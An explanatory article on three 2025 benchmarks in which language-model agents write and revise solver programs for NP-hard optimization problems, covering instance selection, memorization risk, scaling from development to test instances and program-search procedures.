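# Benchmarks in Which Language-Model Agents Write Solvers for NP-hard Optimization Problems

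## NP-hard optimization problems and the task set for the agent

In a combinatorial optimization problem, the goal is to find the best arrangement among a finite but usually enormous number of possible ones, such as the shortest round trip through a list of cities, the timetable that finishes a set of jobs soonest, or the fewest boxes that will hold a pile of goods. Airlines, parcel carriers and chip designers face such problems daily, and they mostly rely on software that specialists have refined over decades. In 2025 several research groups tested whether a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could write such software. They gave the model a description of a problem and let it work as an agent, meaning that it could repeatedly run its code, read the results and revise. They then scored the finished program on cases the agent had not seen. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues,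 2025) contains 36 such problems, *HeuriGym* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains nine, and *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains eight.

### A small example

Suppose a parcel company has four customers and two vans that can each hold 10 parcels. Each van makes one trip along a street grid, starting and ending at the depot.

| Customer | Position, seen from the depot | Parcels |
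|---|---|---|
| A | 5 blocks east | 6 |
| B | 5 blocks east, 1 north | 5 |
| C | 1 block east, 4 north | 4 |
| D | 3 blocks west | 3 |

Each van holds 10 parcels, and the shortest plan within that limit is 34 blocks long, with one van serving A and D and the other B and C. The only other division that meets the limit pairs A with C and B with D, and takes 36 blocks. Sending one van to the neighbours A and B and the other to C and D would take only 28 blocks, 12 for the first route and 16 for the second, but A and B together expect 11 parcels.

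This is one instance, or concrete case, of the capacitated vehicle routing problem. The objective value is the number of blocks driven. The constraints are that the van can't exceed its capacity and that every customer must be visited. A feasible solution satisfies all the constraints, even if it is a poor one like the 36-block plan. The 28-block plan is shorter but infeasible, so it can't be used.

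Sun and colleagues write this as a single quantity to minimize, h(x; p) = f(x; p) + g(x; p), where p is the instance, x a proposed solution and f the objective value. The term g is zero if x satisfies every constraint and infinite otherwise, so a van one parcel over its limit gets the same penalty as a van a thousand parcels over.

### What NP-hardness implies

With four customers, one can compare the plans on paper, but the number of plans grows quickly as customers are added. A single van with 20 customers has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would take almost 39 years. With 25 customers, it would take about 246 million years.

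A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions is not necessarily hard. Protein sequence design, one of the nine problems in *HeuriGym*, has 2ⁿ candidates for a protein with n building blocks, and nobody knew whether a fast algorithm existed until Kleinberg published one in 1999. *HeuriGym* accordingly describes most of its problems, but not all, as NP-hard. *CO-Bench* also includes the plain assignment problem, which is to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and textbooks give a fast exact method for it.

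Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size n (n², for example, but not 2ⁿ). The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Many routing, scheduling and packing problems are NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, but this remains unproved.

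The claim concerns only methods that are fast and exact on every instance. It does not rule out methods that are fast on many of the instances people care about, or methods that usually get close to the optimum without guaranteeing it. In FrontierCO's test data, for example, Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver, finds the optimum of all 20 of the easier facility-location instances, each with 1,000 possible sites and 1,000 customers. The Steiner tree problem asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects given points in a network. The specialized solver SCIP-Jack solves it in minutes on networks with tens of thousands of nodes. Yet Feng and colleagues report that an hour is too short for the same solver on most of a collection of artificial networks with 64 to 4,096 nodes. The structure of a network therefore affects difficulty at least as much as its size.

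### Exact solvers and heuristics

Given enough time, an exact solver returns an optimal solution and a proof that nothing better exists. A common technique is branch and bound. The solver splits the candidates into groups, computes for each group a bound that no member can beat, and discards any group whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. In the example, once the solver has found the 34-block plan, it can discard all plans that pair B with D without examining each one if it proves that every such plan takes at least 35 blocks. If time runs out first, the solver can still report the best solution it has found and a bound on how far that solution may be from the optimum.

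A heuristic looks for good solutions without proving that they are optimal. The term "classical solver" covers both exact solvers and heuristics, provided people designed them without machine learning. Gurobi and SCIP-Jack are exact, while LKH-3, a leading program for the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities), is a heuristic. A tight time limit usually makes it impossible to prove a solution optimal. Sun and colleagues allow ten seconds per instance, which they say is too short to solve most of their test instances exactly, so an agent has good reason to write a heuristic.

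Many heuristics for these problems build on local search, which starts from a feasible solution, tries small changes and keeps those that improve the objective value. For example, swapping C and D between the vans turns the 36-block plan above into the 34-block plan. The search stops when no small change helps, but the solution may still be far from optimal.

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that worsens the solution so that it can escape such dead ends. If a change adds d blocks, the algorithm accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), and it lowers T, the "temperature", as it runs. A change that adds two blocks has a 37% chance of being accepted at T = 2 and less than a 2% chance at T = 0.5.

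Large neighbourhood search makes bigger changes by removing a sizeable part of the solution, for example a fifth of the customers from their routes, and then reinserting that part as well as it can. Like simulated annealing, it is a metaheuristic, a general method that a programmer has to adapt to the problem, in this case by deciding which customers to remove and how to reinsert them.

### Why researchers use these problems as tests

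Finding good routes for thousands of customers may take hours, but a short program can check a proposed set of routes almost instantly by adding up parcels and distances. Even when nobody knows the optimum, one can rank two feasible solutions and compare both with the best-known solution, which is the best that anyone has recorded for the instance.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with two common ways of grading language models: exams with fixed answers and votes on which of two replies is better. Grading solutions to an optimization problem requires neither. Exams become less useful over time. By 2025, leading models scored above 80% on several widely used ones, and the questions may leak into later models' training data. Votes can be used to grade open-ended tasks, but voters may reward layout and emoji over substance.

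They also argue that hard problems are difficult to memorize. This seems right for solutions, since a model cannot have memorized the best routes for an instance that was not in its training data. It is more doubtful for algorithms, because that data very likely included many programs for routing vans. Chen and colleagues therefore leave the most famous textbook problems out of their suite.

Fast checking also has limits. The objective value is often a stand-in for what people want, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A protein sequence with an excellent score, for example, still has to be tested in the laboratory. Checking an algorithm also takes more computation than checking one solution, because the only way to grade an algorithm is to run it on many instances. Programs that used the full hour allowed for each of the 416 test instances in FrontierCO would occupy a single processor core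 for more than 17 days.

### Three tasks for a language model

Researchers have put optimization problems to language models in three ways, and success at one of them tells us rather little about the others.

In the simplest kind of task, the prompt describes a small instance in words and the model replies with a solution in words. NPHardEval (Fan and colleagues, 2024) and GraphArena (Tang and colleagues, 2025) are benchmarks of this kind. In the van example, the prompt would list the four customers and the model would reply with two routes. The model does any searching in its own text and has to start again for each instance, so the instances are tiny. Sun and colleagues report that those in NPHardEval have at most 24 variables. They also consider large language models inefficient solvers in general, because running the models takes so much computation.

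In the translation task, the model turns a word problem into the input of an existing solver. The NL4Opt competition of 2022 started this line of work. For the vans, the model would define variables for the possible legs of each route, state that no van carries more than 10 parcels, and leave the optimization to a solver such as Gurobi. The task tests careful reading and formalization. By Sun and colleagues' count, no instance in the NL4Opt test set has more than three variables.

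CO-Bench, HeuriGym and FrontierCO belong to a third kind of task, in which the model writes the whole algorithm. For the traveling salesman problem in FrontierCO, the agent receives a description of the problem and an empty Python function called "solve", which must take a list of coordinates and return an order in which to visit them. The finished program then runs on the test instances without the model, so the instances can be far too large to fit in a prompt. They have up to 11,000 variables in CO-Bench and up to 10 million cities in FrontierCO.

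Sun and colleagues state the goal formally. Let D be the distribution of instances, and let A be an algorithm, which for them means any Python program short enough for the model to output. The task is to find the A that minimizes the expected value of h(x; p), where p is an instance drawn from D and x is A's solution to it. The expectation also runs over the algorithm's own random choices, since methods like simulated annealing can give a different answer on every run. Because h is infinite for an infeasible solution, an algorithm with any chance of producing one has an infinite expected value of h. In practice, the suites use bounded scores.

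### From one function to a whole program

Researchers were already using language models to find algorithms before 2025. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which combines a language model with evolutionary search over programs. It found heuristics that outperformed human-designed ones on bin packing and on the cap set problem, which involves choosing as many points as possible in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. For bin packing, people had already written the loop that takes the items one at a time and puts each into a bin, and the model wrote only the function that rates the bins for the next item. EoH (short for Evolution of Heuristics) and ReEvo, both from 2024, made the search more efficient and extended it to more routing and scheduling problems, but they still had the model fill in part of a fixed template.

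A template is a sensible choice for finding a better packing rule. It keeps the search small and can rule out infeasible solutions altogether, because a bad rating function wastes space but never overfills a bin. But it makes the model's own ability harder to judge, since part of the credit for any good result belongs to whoever wrote the template. Sun and colleagues also complain that the earlier studies typically covered four to seven problems and often depended on prompts that people had tailored to each one. *HeuriGym* reports that EoH, ReEvo and a similar framework originally dealt with programs of under 20 lines, while its own problems typically call for more than 300. The newer suites still use FunSearch and ReEvo as search procedures, to choose which earlier program the model should revise and what to show it, but apply them to complete programs.

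The basic facts about the three suites are as follows. AAAI and ICLR are both large conferences on artificial intelligence.

| | CO-Bench | HeuriGym | FrontierCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
| First version | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Venue | AAAI 2026 | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
| Problems | 36 | 9 | 8 |
| Instances | 6,482 | 218 | 416 (239 easy, 177 hard) |
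| Time limit per instance | 10 seconds | 10 to 300 seconds, depending on the problem | 1 hour |
| Processor | one CPU | up to 8 CPU cores | one CPU core |

The total for FrontierCO is the sum of the instance counts in the paper's data overview. For one of the scheduling sets, the overview lists 20 instances and the appendix lists 24.

CO-Bench and FrontierCO come from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, and FrontierCO follows CO-Bench's protocol for selecting agents. HeuriGym comes from a separate team at Cornell, Harvard and NVIDIA, so a finding shared by all three benchmarks is better confirmed than one shared only by CO-Bench and FrontierCO. FrontierCO also has a wider purpose, since most of the machine-learning methods it tests are neural networks trained for particular problems, and only three are language-model agents.

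The time limits differ by a factor of up to 360, which affects which programs do well. Six of the nine problems in HeuriGym have the same ten-second limit as CO-Bench but allow more processor cores. Feng and colleagues chose a one-hour limit because most solvers may need that long to find even one feasible solution on instances as large as theirs.

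## How problems and test instances are chosen

After choosing the problems for a benchmark, researchers can generate new instances or take existing ones from public archives, where operations researchers have deposited test data for decades, often with the best solutions found so far. Public instances let researchers compare a new program with earlier results on the same data. Feng and colleagues add that generated instances can vary with the random seed and even the Python version, which makes scores hard to compare across papers. However, a language model's training data may include the public instances, along with their solutions and the algorithms that produced those solutions.

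### Three selection rules

Sun and colleagues chose the 36 problems in CO-Bench to cover a broad range, and took most of them from OR-Library, an archive that the operations researcher John Beasley introduced in 1990. They group the problems into eight categories: packing, cutting, facility location, scheduling, routing, assignment, trees, and graphs and sets. Some are textbook classics, such as bin packing, graph colouring and the traveling salesman problem. Others come from particular industries, such as loading containers under weight restrictions or scheduling aircraft landings. The publications they cite for the problems date from 1967 to 2018. Each problem has 180 test instances on average. Sun and colleagues wrote the problem descriptions by hand, as well as the code that loads the instances and scores the solutions.

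*HeuriGym* puts more emphasis on avoiding memorization, so it uses problems that few people have written about. A problem qualified only if its most-cited paper had fewer than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar as of May 2025. The benchmark leaves out the traveling salesman problem and satisfiability (deciding whether a logical formula can be made true) because both appear so often in public datasets. Each of the nine selected problems also had to have a clear description in words without pictures, a vast number of possible solutions, instances in small and large sizes, and an expert method with reproducible results.

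| Field | Problem | What the program has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Operator scheduling | The fastest timetable for a circuit's operations on limited hardware |
| Chip design | Technology mapping | The fewest standard logic blocks that can implement a circuit |
| Chip design | Global routing | Paths for a chip's wires that avoid congestion |
| Compilers | E-graph extraction | The cheapest of many equivalent forms of a program |
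| Compilers | Intra-operator parallelism | The best way to split a neural network's computations among processors |
| Biology | Protein sequence design | The sequence that best fits a given protein shape |
| Biology | Mendelian error detection | The smallest set of errors that explains why genetic data contradict a family tree |
| Logistics | Airline crew pairing | The cheapest set of crew rotations that covers all flights |
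| Logistics | Pickup and delivery with time windows | The best routes for vehicles that collect and deliver goods at set times |

The suite has about 24 instances per problem. In intra-operator parallelism, the number of candidate solutions for one instance can reach 10⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰. A model may fail on an obscure problem because it misunderstood the description. To reduce that risk, a person drafted each description, asked a weaker language model, such as DeepSeek-V3, to point out anything unclear, and revised the text until nothing ambiguous remained. Chen and colleagues assume that a stronger model will understand whatever a weaker one does. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the nine models they later tested.

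FrontierCO returns to famous problems but uses much harder instances. Feng and colleagues assembled an easy set and a hard set for each of its eight problems. The easy instances were once difficult, but today's best solvers can handle them, often coming within 1% of the optimum in an hour. Researchers use the hard instances to test leading methods, and these instances remain open or take a great deal of computation to solve.

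| Problem | Sources | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | Second DIMACS Challenge, BHOSLIB | 36 graphs (for their size, see below) | 16 graphs, 1,150 to 4,000 nodes |
| Dominating set | PACE Challenge 2025 | 20 graphs, 2,671 to 675,952 nodes | 20 graphs, 1,053,686 to 4,298,062 nodes |
| Traveling salesman | TSPLib, Eighth DIMACS Challenge | 29 instances, 1,002 to 18,512 cities | 19 instances, 10,000 to 10 million cities |
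| Vehicle routing | Research papers of 1998 and 2019 | 20 instances, 200 to 483 customers | 10 instances, 3,000 to 30,000 customers |
| Facility location | Two research papers of 2009 | 20 instances, 1,000 sites and 1,000 customers | 30 instances, 2,000 sites and 2,000 customers |
| p-median | Research papers of 2000 to 2021 | 31 instances, 100 to 4,461 sites | 12 instances, 10,510 to 498,378 sites |
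| Flexible job shop | Research papers of 2012 and 2021 | 60 instances, 10 to 20 machines | 20 instances, 20 to 60 machines |
| Steiner tree | Research papers of 2001 and 2014 | 23 networks, 7,565 to 71,184 nodes | 50 networks, 64 to 4,096 nodes |

In the first two problems, the input is a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. In one, the program has to find the largest independent set, which is a set of nodes with no links between them. In the other, it has to find the smallest dominating set, which is a set of nodes such that every other node is linked to at least one member. In the p-median problem, the program has to place a fixed number of sites so that the total distance from each customer to the nearest site is as small as possible. In a flexible job shop, each step of a job can run on any of several machines.

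CO-Bench and FrontierCO, the two suites from Carnegie Mellon University, both include the traveling salesman problem, independent set, capacitated facility location and the capacitated p-median problem. HeuriGym's problems are more unusual, although its airline crew pairing problem is closely related to the crew scheduling problem in CO-Bench.

### Memorized solutions

A test instance that is hidden from the agent can still be in the model's training data, and for many public instances the solution can be there too.

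FrontierCO's easy independent-set graphs, for example, come from the Second DIMACS Implementation Challenge of 1992–1993, in which researchers competed to find large cliques, sets of nodes that are all linked to one another. Feng and colleagues turned these graphs into independent-set instances by taking their complements. The complement of a graph has the same nodes but links two of them exactly where the original does not, so every clique in the original is an independent set in the complement. The web page *DIMACS benchmark set*, from the Brussels research laboratory IRIDIA, lists the nodes in the best cliques for these graphs. For a graph called C4000.5, it gives 44 different cliques of 18 nodes each, the largest possible size. Anyone who keeps the original node numbering can copy an optimal answer from the page.

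Feng and colleagues publish their data on Hugging Face under the account CO-Bench. The file *FrontierCO/MIS/config.py* there lists easy test graphs by name with their best-known values, which match the clique sizes on the Brussels page, for example 18 for C4000.5. A program with access to these values would know when it can stop searching, but it would still have to work out which nodes to choose.

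It would still be hard for an agent to use a memorized solution. The agent does not see the test instances, so it would have to guess that a certain graph will be tested, write code that recognizes the graph, and reproduce the solution from memory. An agent might manage this for C4000.5, where the best clique has 18 nodes, but hardly for MANN_a81, another graph in the easy set, where it has 1,100. Memorized solutions were probably a minor problem for the models of 2024 and 2025. The risk is greater for later models, whose training data may include the benchmarks' own repositories.

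Feng and colleagues present the hard sets as partial protection against memorization, because many of the instances have no known optimum and are beyond the reach of existing heuristics. But an instance without a known optimum usually still has a published best-known solution. FrontierCO measures the distance from that solution, so a program that reproduced it would receive a perfect score.

The optimum is known for some of FrontierCO's hard instances. The 16 hard independent-set graphs come from BHOSLIB (Benchmarks with Hidden Optimum Solutions), whose generator chose a solution first and then built the graph around it, so the size of the optimum is known from the start. According to IRIDIA's *BHOSLIB benchmark set*, last updated in 2015, researchers had reached that size on 15 of the 16 graphs. On the largest, their best solution had 98 nodes, while the optimum has 100. Conversely, for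 three graphs in the easy set, C500.9, C1000.9 and C2000.9, IRIDIA gives the size of the best clique found only as a lower bound on the optimum. The "hard" label in FrontierCO thus describes how difficult an instance is for solvers and is a poor guide to whether the answer is public.

Newly published instances are safer from memorization. Feng and colleagues found no best-known solutions for the dominating-set graphs from PACE 2025, a programming contest on hard graph problems, so they had to compute their own reference solutions. A model released in late 2024 could not have memorized solutions that did not yet exist. This protection ends once someone publishes good solutions and newer models train on them.

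Private instances stay useful as tests for longer because a program cannot contain memorized solutions to them. Chen and colleagues hold back several hundred instances as private test sets for future release, but each set loses this protection once they release it. The scores in their paper come from the public instances.

### Memorized algorithms

Using private, new or open instances does not stop a model from relying on memorized algorithms, since a known method also works on unseen instances. Of the three suites, only HeuriGym tries to address this through its choice of problems. Chen and colleagues describe its citation limit as a practical rule that makes memorization less likely.

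The limit removes the problems for which a model could probably reproduce a complete program from memory. It is less effective against methods that carry over from one problem to another. Pickup and delivery with time windows, for example, is a variant of vehicle routing, so a programmer can adapt the standard ways to insert a customer into a route or swap customers between routes. The number of citations also measures how often researchers refer to a paper, not how much code for the problem is online.

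HeuriGym's citation limit also conflicts somewhat with its demand for a reproducible expert method. Every problem in the suite has a known method that works well, since the suite needs one for comparison. Its public repository also includes reference implementations of these methods, which the developers of later models may collect as training data.

Technology mapping shows how hard it is to separate recall from reasoning. The task is to cover a logic circuit with as few lookup tables as possible, where a lookup table is a small block that can compute any function of up to six inputs. The expert method is ABC, a program from Berkeley. It lists the pieces of the circuit that would fit into one table, then combines them by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. In *HeuriGym*'s case study, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model from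 2025, began with naive mappings and reached dynamic programming with pruning after several revisions. *HeuriGym* reports that the best models can mimic strategies similar to the expert's. The model may have worked out the method from the feedback or remembered it from descriptions of tools like ABC, and its score would be the same either way.

A model that has read the literature on public instances may also choose an algorithm and settings suited to them, even if it has not memorized any instance and does not recite code. Researchers have tested their methods on the DIMACS graphs for over 30 years. As late as 2011, a new algorithm set a record on one of them by finding a 1,100-node clique in MANN_a81. The methods that became well known are partly those that do well on these graphs, and authors often report the settings that worked best. CO-Bench is open to the same objection, because its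 instances also come largely from an archive that researchers have used for decades.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that needs a routing program will not mind if the model wrote it from memory, as long as it works on the company's own instances. But the objection is serious if someone takes a high score as evidence that the model can invent algorithms. Chen and colleagues say they want to test reasoning rather than the repetition of well-known algorithms, and their choice of problems makes such repetition harder but not impossible.

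### From small development instances to large test instances

The agent improves its program on the development set, and the benchmark then scores the program on the test set. If the two sets are very similar, the agent can tune its program to details they happen to share. If they are very different, feedback from the development set may mislead the agent. HeuriGym and FrontierCO deliberately test programs on larger instances than the agent has worked with.

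In HeuriGym, the agent gets feedback on five small instances per problem, which Chen and colleagues call the demonstration set. The test instances are at least ten times as large. In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues take the test instances from archives, contests and papers but generate the development instances artificially. The difference in size between the two sets is especially great for facility location, where the program decides which sites to open and which site serves each customer. The agent can tune its program on instances with 100 sites and 100 customers. The hard test instances have 2,000 of each, so the number of possible site-customer pairs grows from 10,000 to 4 million.

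Suppose the agent writes a local search that tries closing one site and opening another, and recalculates the cost for every customer each time. With n sites and n customers, one round of trials takes roughly n³ steps. If a round takes one second on a development instance, it will take 20³ = 8,000 seconds on a hard test instance, more than twice the one-hour limit. The program would look excellent during development but would not complete a single round in the test. The agent has to foresee this problem, because it won't show up in the feedback. Like a careful programmer, it could have the program check the elapsed time or try only the most promising exchanges.

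For independent set, the difference in size is much smaller. The development graphs have 800 to 1,200 nodes. According to IRIDIA's list, five of the hard test graphs have 1,150 nodes, five have 1,272, five have 1,534 and one has 4,000. All but one are at most 28% larger than the largest development graph.

The Steiner tree problem falls between these cases. Its hard test set includes hypercubes, which generalize the square and the cube to higher dimensions. A hypercube of dimension d has 2ᵈ nodes, each linked to d others, and its regularity makes good solutions difficult to find. The list of development files in CO-Bench's *FrontierCO / STP /valid_instances* contains ten hypercubes of dimensions 6 to 10 and five networks with far larger files. The agent therefore gets feedback on the same structure that makes the test instances hard. The largest development hypercube has 1,024 nodes, a quarter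 of the 4,096 nodes in the largest hard test network.

A low score in FrontierCO can therefore mean different things for different problems. The hard independent-set graphs are roughly the size of those the agent has worked with, so a low score on them probably reflects a weak search. For facility location, a low score may also mean that the agent chose a good method that was too slow on instances twenty times the size of those it had worked with.

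Changes in size and structure can greatly worsen the results of solvers that learn from examples. LEHD, a neural network for routing problems, had come within 0.72% of the reference solutions on an earlier traveling-salesman benchmark. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the gap was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set. They attribute much of the increase to the practice of training and testing such networks on artificial instances of one fixed size. A program written by an agent has no trained weights that depend on size, but it may contain constants, such as a number of iterations, that the agent chose because they worked on small instances.

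Small instances can still be useful. Chen and colleagues varied the number of demonstration instances given to Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro on the pickup and delivery problem. The model scored 0.42 with five instances, 0.28 with three and 0.24 with none on HeuriGym's scale, where 1 is expert performance. This is one model on one problem, but the difference is large and suggests that much of what the agent learned from small instances carried over to the large ones.

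### FrontierCO's graphs with 8 million nodes

Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that FrontierCO includes independent-set graphs with up to 8 million nodes. Their data overview gives a range of 1,404 to 7,995,464 nodes for the easy set. These figures are almost certainly wrong and appear to count edges instead of nodes.

The appendix to their paper describes the easy set as the complements of DIMACS clique graphs. A complement has as many nodes as the original, and the largest graph on IRIDIA's list has 4,000. The supposed minimum of 1,404 nodes cannot be right either, because CO-Bench's configuration file includes the 125-node graph C125.9 in the easy set.

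The numbers fit the links. A graph with n nodes can have at most n(n − 1)/2 links, and its complement has all the links that the original lacks. The calculation for two of the graphs follows.

| | MANN_a27 | C4000.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 378 | 4,000 |
| Possible links | 71,253 | 7,998,000 |
| Links in the original graph | 70,551 | 4,000,268 |
| Links in the complement | 702 | 3,997,732 |
| Twice the links in the complement | 1,404 | 7,995,464 |

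The last row matches both ends of the published range exactly. Among the graphs on IRIDIA's list, MANN_a27 and C4000.5 also have the complements with the fewest and the most links, as expected if the range runs from the smallest count to the largest. IRIDIA gives the number of nodes and links for both graphs. The original table from DIMACS, the research centre that organized the challenge, has the same numbers for MANN_a27 but does not list C4000.5.

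The factor of two may have arisen because graph software often stores each link twice, once in each direction, and someone read the number of stored links as the number of nodes. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 still gives the figure of 8 million, and the text of Feng and colleagues' conference slides contains neither the figure nor a correction.

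The mistake does not affect the scores, since the solvers ran on the graphs themselves, but it changes what the results can show about scale. Feng and colleagues contrast their reported 8 million nodes with the 11,000 in an earlier evaluation of neural networks on independent set. If the largest graph has 4,000 nodes, FrontierCO's independent-set graphs are smaller than those in the earlier work. Evidence about solvers on graphs with millions of nodes then has to come from the dominating-set instances, which have up to 4.3 million.

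## How the agent writes and revises its program

In all three suites, the agent follows the same loop of writing, running and revising a program. The suites differ in how many revisions they allow, what information the model gets about a failed program, and which search procedures were tried for choosing the earlier program to revise.

### One run, step by step

*HeuriGym* illustrates operator scheduling with a small circuit that performs two multiplications, n1 and n2, and then a subtraction, n3, that needs both results. A multiplication takes three clock cycles, a subtraction takes one, and the chip has two multipliers. The program has to give each operation a start time so that the circuit finishes as early as possible. The best schedule starts both multiplications at cycle 0 and the subtraction at cycle 3, finishing in four cycles.

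The model first receives general instructions, which specify the number of processor cores, the time limit, the Python version and the three external libraries it may use, and tell it to reply with code only. The problem description follows, with background, the objective and constraints in mathematical notation, and the exact format of the input and output files. The prompt ends with an empty function called "solve", which takes the names of the input file and the solution file. The model gets no hints about algorithms or data structures and has to write all the code, including the part that reads the input file.

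The benchmark runs this first program on the five demonstration instances. Suppose the program starts the subtraction at cycle 2. The schedule is one cycle shorter but infeasible, because the multiplications don't finish until cycle 3. The verifier rejects the schedule and records a diagnostic message. The next prompt contains the input files and the result for each, including error messages. If any instance failed, the model's task is to find and fix the cause. If all passed, its task is to write a better algorithm, with special attention to the instances on which the last program did poorly.

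Real first programs often fail more badly than this. On operator scheduling, the first program by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to run on any instance, but within five rounds the model had found feasible schedules for all of them. Over the whole suite, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 53% of the instances feasibly with its first program, 70% within five rounds and 75% within ten. An instance counts as solved if any program up to that round solved it, so these shares cannot fall between rounds, and no single program necessarily solved 75% of the instances.

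In CO-Bench, the agent has a Linux machine and the development instances, and submits its programs to a separate evaluation system that returns their scores. It cannot see the scoring code. In Sun and colleagues' formal description of the loop, the model at step t reads a history Hₜ, which contains its reasoning, its action and the result of that action for every earlier step, and then produces its next reasoning and action. In practice, a prompt usually has room for only part of this history, and the search procedures differ mainly in which part they include.

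In one run on the traveling salesman problem, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, first made its code faster by using array operations and a k-d tree, a data structure for finding nearby cities quickly. It then increased the number of search iterations and added random perturbations to escape dead ends. Later it added simulated annealing and made some settings depend on the size of the instance. After 64 steps, the agent can make no more revisions, and the benchmark takes the program with the best development score and runs it on the test set.

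### The budgets

| | CO-Bench | HeuriGym | FrontierCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds or steps per run | 64 | 10 | 64 |
| Development instances per problem | Several | About 5 | 15 to 20 for most problems |
| Time limit per instance | 10 seconds | 10 to 300 seconds | 300 seconds in development, 3,600 in the test |
| Processor | One core | Up to 8 cores | One core |
| Models used to compare search procedures | o3-mini, GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |

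The HeuriGym problems with more than 10 seconds are intra-operator parallelism and pickup and delivery, with 60 seconds each, and global routing, with 300.

Only FrontierCO sets different time limits for development and the test, probably to save computing time. With 20 development instances and 300 seconds for each, one step can take 100 minutes of processor time, and 64 steps can take 107 hours. With the test limit of one hour per instance, the same run could take 1,280 hours, or more than 53 days.

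Using a shorter time limit during development can mislead the agent, because the feedback favours programs that improve quickly at the start. Feng and colleagues tell the model to write for a limit of 3,600 seconds but stop its programs after 300 seconds during development. A simulated annealing program that lowers its temperature gradually over an hour will have completed only a twelfth of its schedule by then, so it will still be accepting many changes that worsen the solution and will probably score badly. A program that cools down in five minutes will look better in development but may make poor use of the remaining 55 minutes in the test.

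FrontierCO's instructions also call for a program that produces a series of solutions, each better than the one before. Its empty function uses Python's "yield" keyword, which lets a function hand over a result and keep running. The program can therefore search until the hour is up, and its latest solution is still kept. In CO-Bench, by contrast, a program that runs slightly over ten seconds scores zero on that instance, even if it found an excellent solution after two seconds.

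### The search procedures

Best-of-N, the simplest procedure, generates N programs independently, without showing the model its earlier attempts, and keeps the one with the best development score. This can work well because only one program has to be good. If 5% of a model's programs are good, the chance that at least one of 64 is good is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. But the model's output has to vary. HeuriGym's main experiments turn the randomness off for most models, and under that setting all 64 requests would in principle return the same program. When Chen and colleagues turned up the randomness for three models, the quality of the solutions rose, but the programs produced feasible solutions for fewer instances.

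In greedy refinement, which Feng and colleagues call Self-Refine, the model receives the best program so far, along with its development results, and tries to improve it. If the new program scores higher, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the next attempt starts from the old one. This is local search applied to programs, so it can get stuck on a program that no small revision improves, even if a different approach would do better.

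FunSearch is designed to avoid this by keeping a population of programs divided into "islands" that develop separately, which prevents one early success from taking over the whole population. At each step it picks an island, selects a few of its programs with a preference for high scores, and prompts the model for a new program that builds on them. It periodically empties the weakest islands and restarts them with copies of good programs from the others. Feng and colleagues use ten islands, show the model two programs at a time and reset the weak islands every two hours. Their budget of 64 programs is small for such a method. FunSearch originally needed thousands of candidates, and 64 programs spread over ten islands come to about six per island.

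EoH stores each heuristic as code and as a short description of the idea, so that the model can reason about the strategy separately from the implementation. The model can look for an idea unlike those of the parent programs, build on what the parents have in common, or change the details of one parent. It then writes code to match.

ReEvo also evolves a population but gives language models two roles. According to *MuEvo* (2026), which uses ReEvo as a baseline, a "reflector" compares two parent programs and suggests how to improve on them, and a "generator" writes the new program. The reflector also condenses its earlier suggestions into longer-term advice, which the generator uses to modify the current best program. HSEvo, a 2025 method by Dat and colleagues, combines similar reflection with a separate search for good parameter values.

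AIDE was first developed for machine-learning engineering. It stores the programs in a tree, where each revised program is a child of the one it revises. At each step, it asks the model to draft a new program, debug a broken one or improve one that works.

Monte Carlo tree search also uses a tree but chooses where to continue with a formula that balances good results against unexplored options. A common version picks the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the branch's score so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose one branch scores 0.80 after 16 visits and another scores 0.70 after two. With c = 0.2, the values are 0.885 and 0.940, so the search continues from the lower-scoring but less explored branch. MCTS-AHD, the method in CO-Bench, also allows a program a larger number of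 direct revisions as the search visits it more often.

### What the loop adds in CO-Bench

Sun and colleagues adapted the prompts and tools of these procedures so that each could produce complete programs, and gave each 64 steps with o3-mini. Scores are averaged, with 1 for matching the best-known solution and 0 for a crash, a timeout or an infeasible solution.

| Procedure | Average score | Problems without a failure on any test instance (of 36) | Test instances within 1% of the best-known value |
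|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.571 | 13 | 19.0% |
| AIDE | 0.753 | 19 | 22.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.762 | 20 | 31.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.774 | 17 | 28.5% |
| ReEvo | 0.774 | 20 | 32.0% |
| Greedy refinement | 0.840 | 20 | 44.8% |
| EoH | 0.840 | 20 | 39.0% |
| FunSearch | 0.842 | 18 | 42.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from making many attempts and picking the best. Best-of-64, which samples programs independently, scores 0.203 higher than a single answer. That is about three quarters of the 0.269 gain from greedy refinement, which revises earlier programs. Revision matters more for getting very close to the best-known solution. Greedy refinement came within 1% of it on 45% of the test instances, compared with 28.5% for best-of-64.

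More elaborate procedures did not reliably score higher. AIDE and Monte Carlo tree search scored slightly below best-of-64, though both produced fully valid programs for more problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that AIDE's debugging may explain its higher share of valid programs. ReEvo's reflections did not raise the average score above that of independent sampling. Chain of Experts, in which several agents with different roles cooperate on one solution, scored 0.295, well below a single direct answer.

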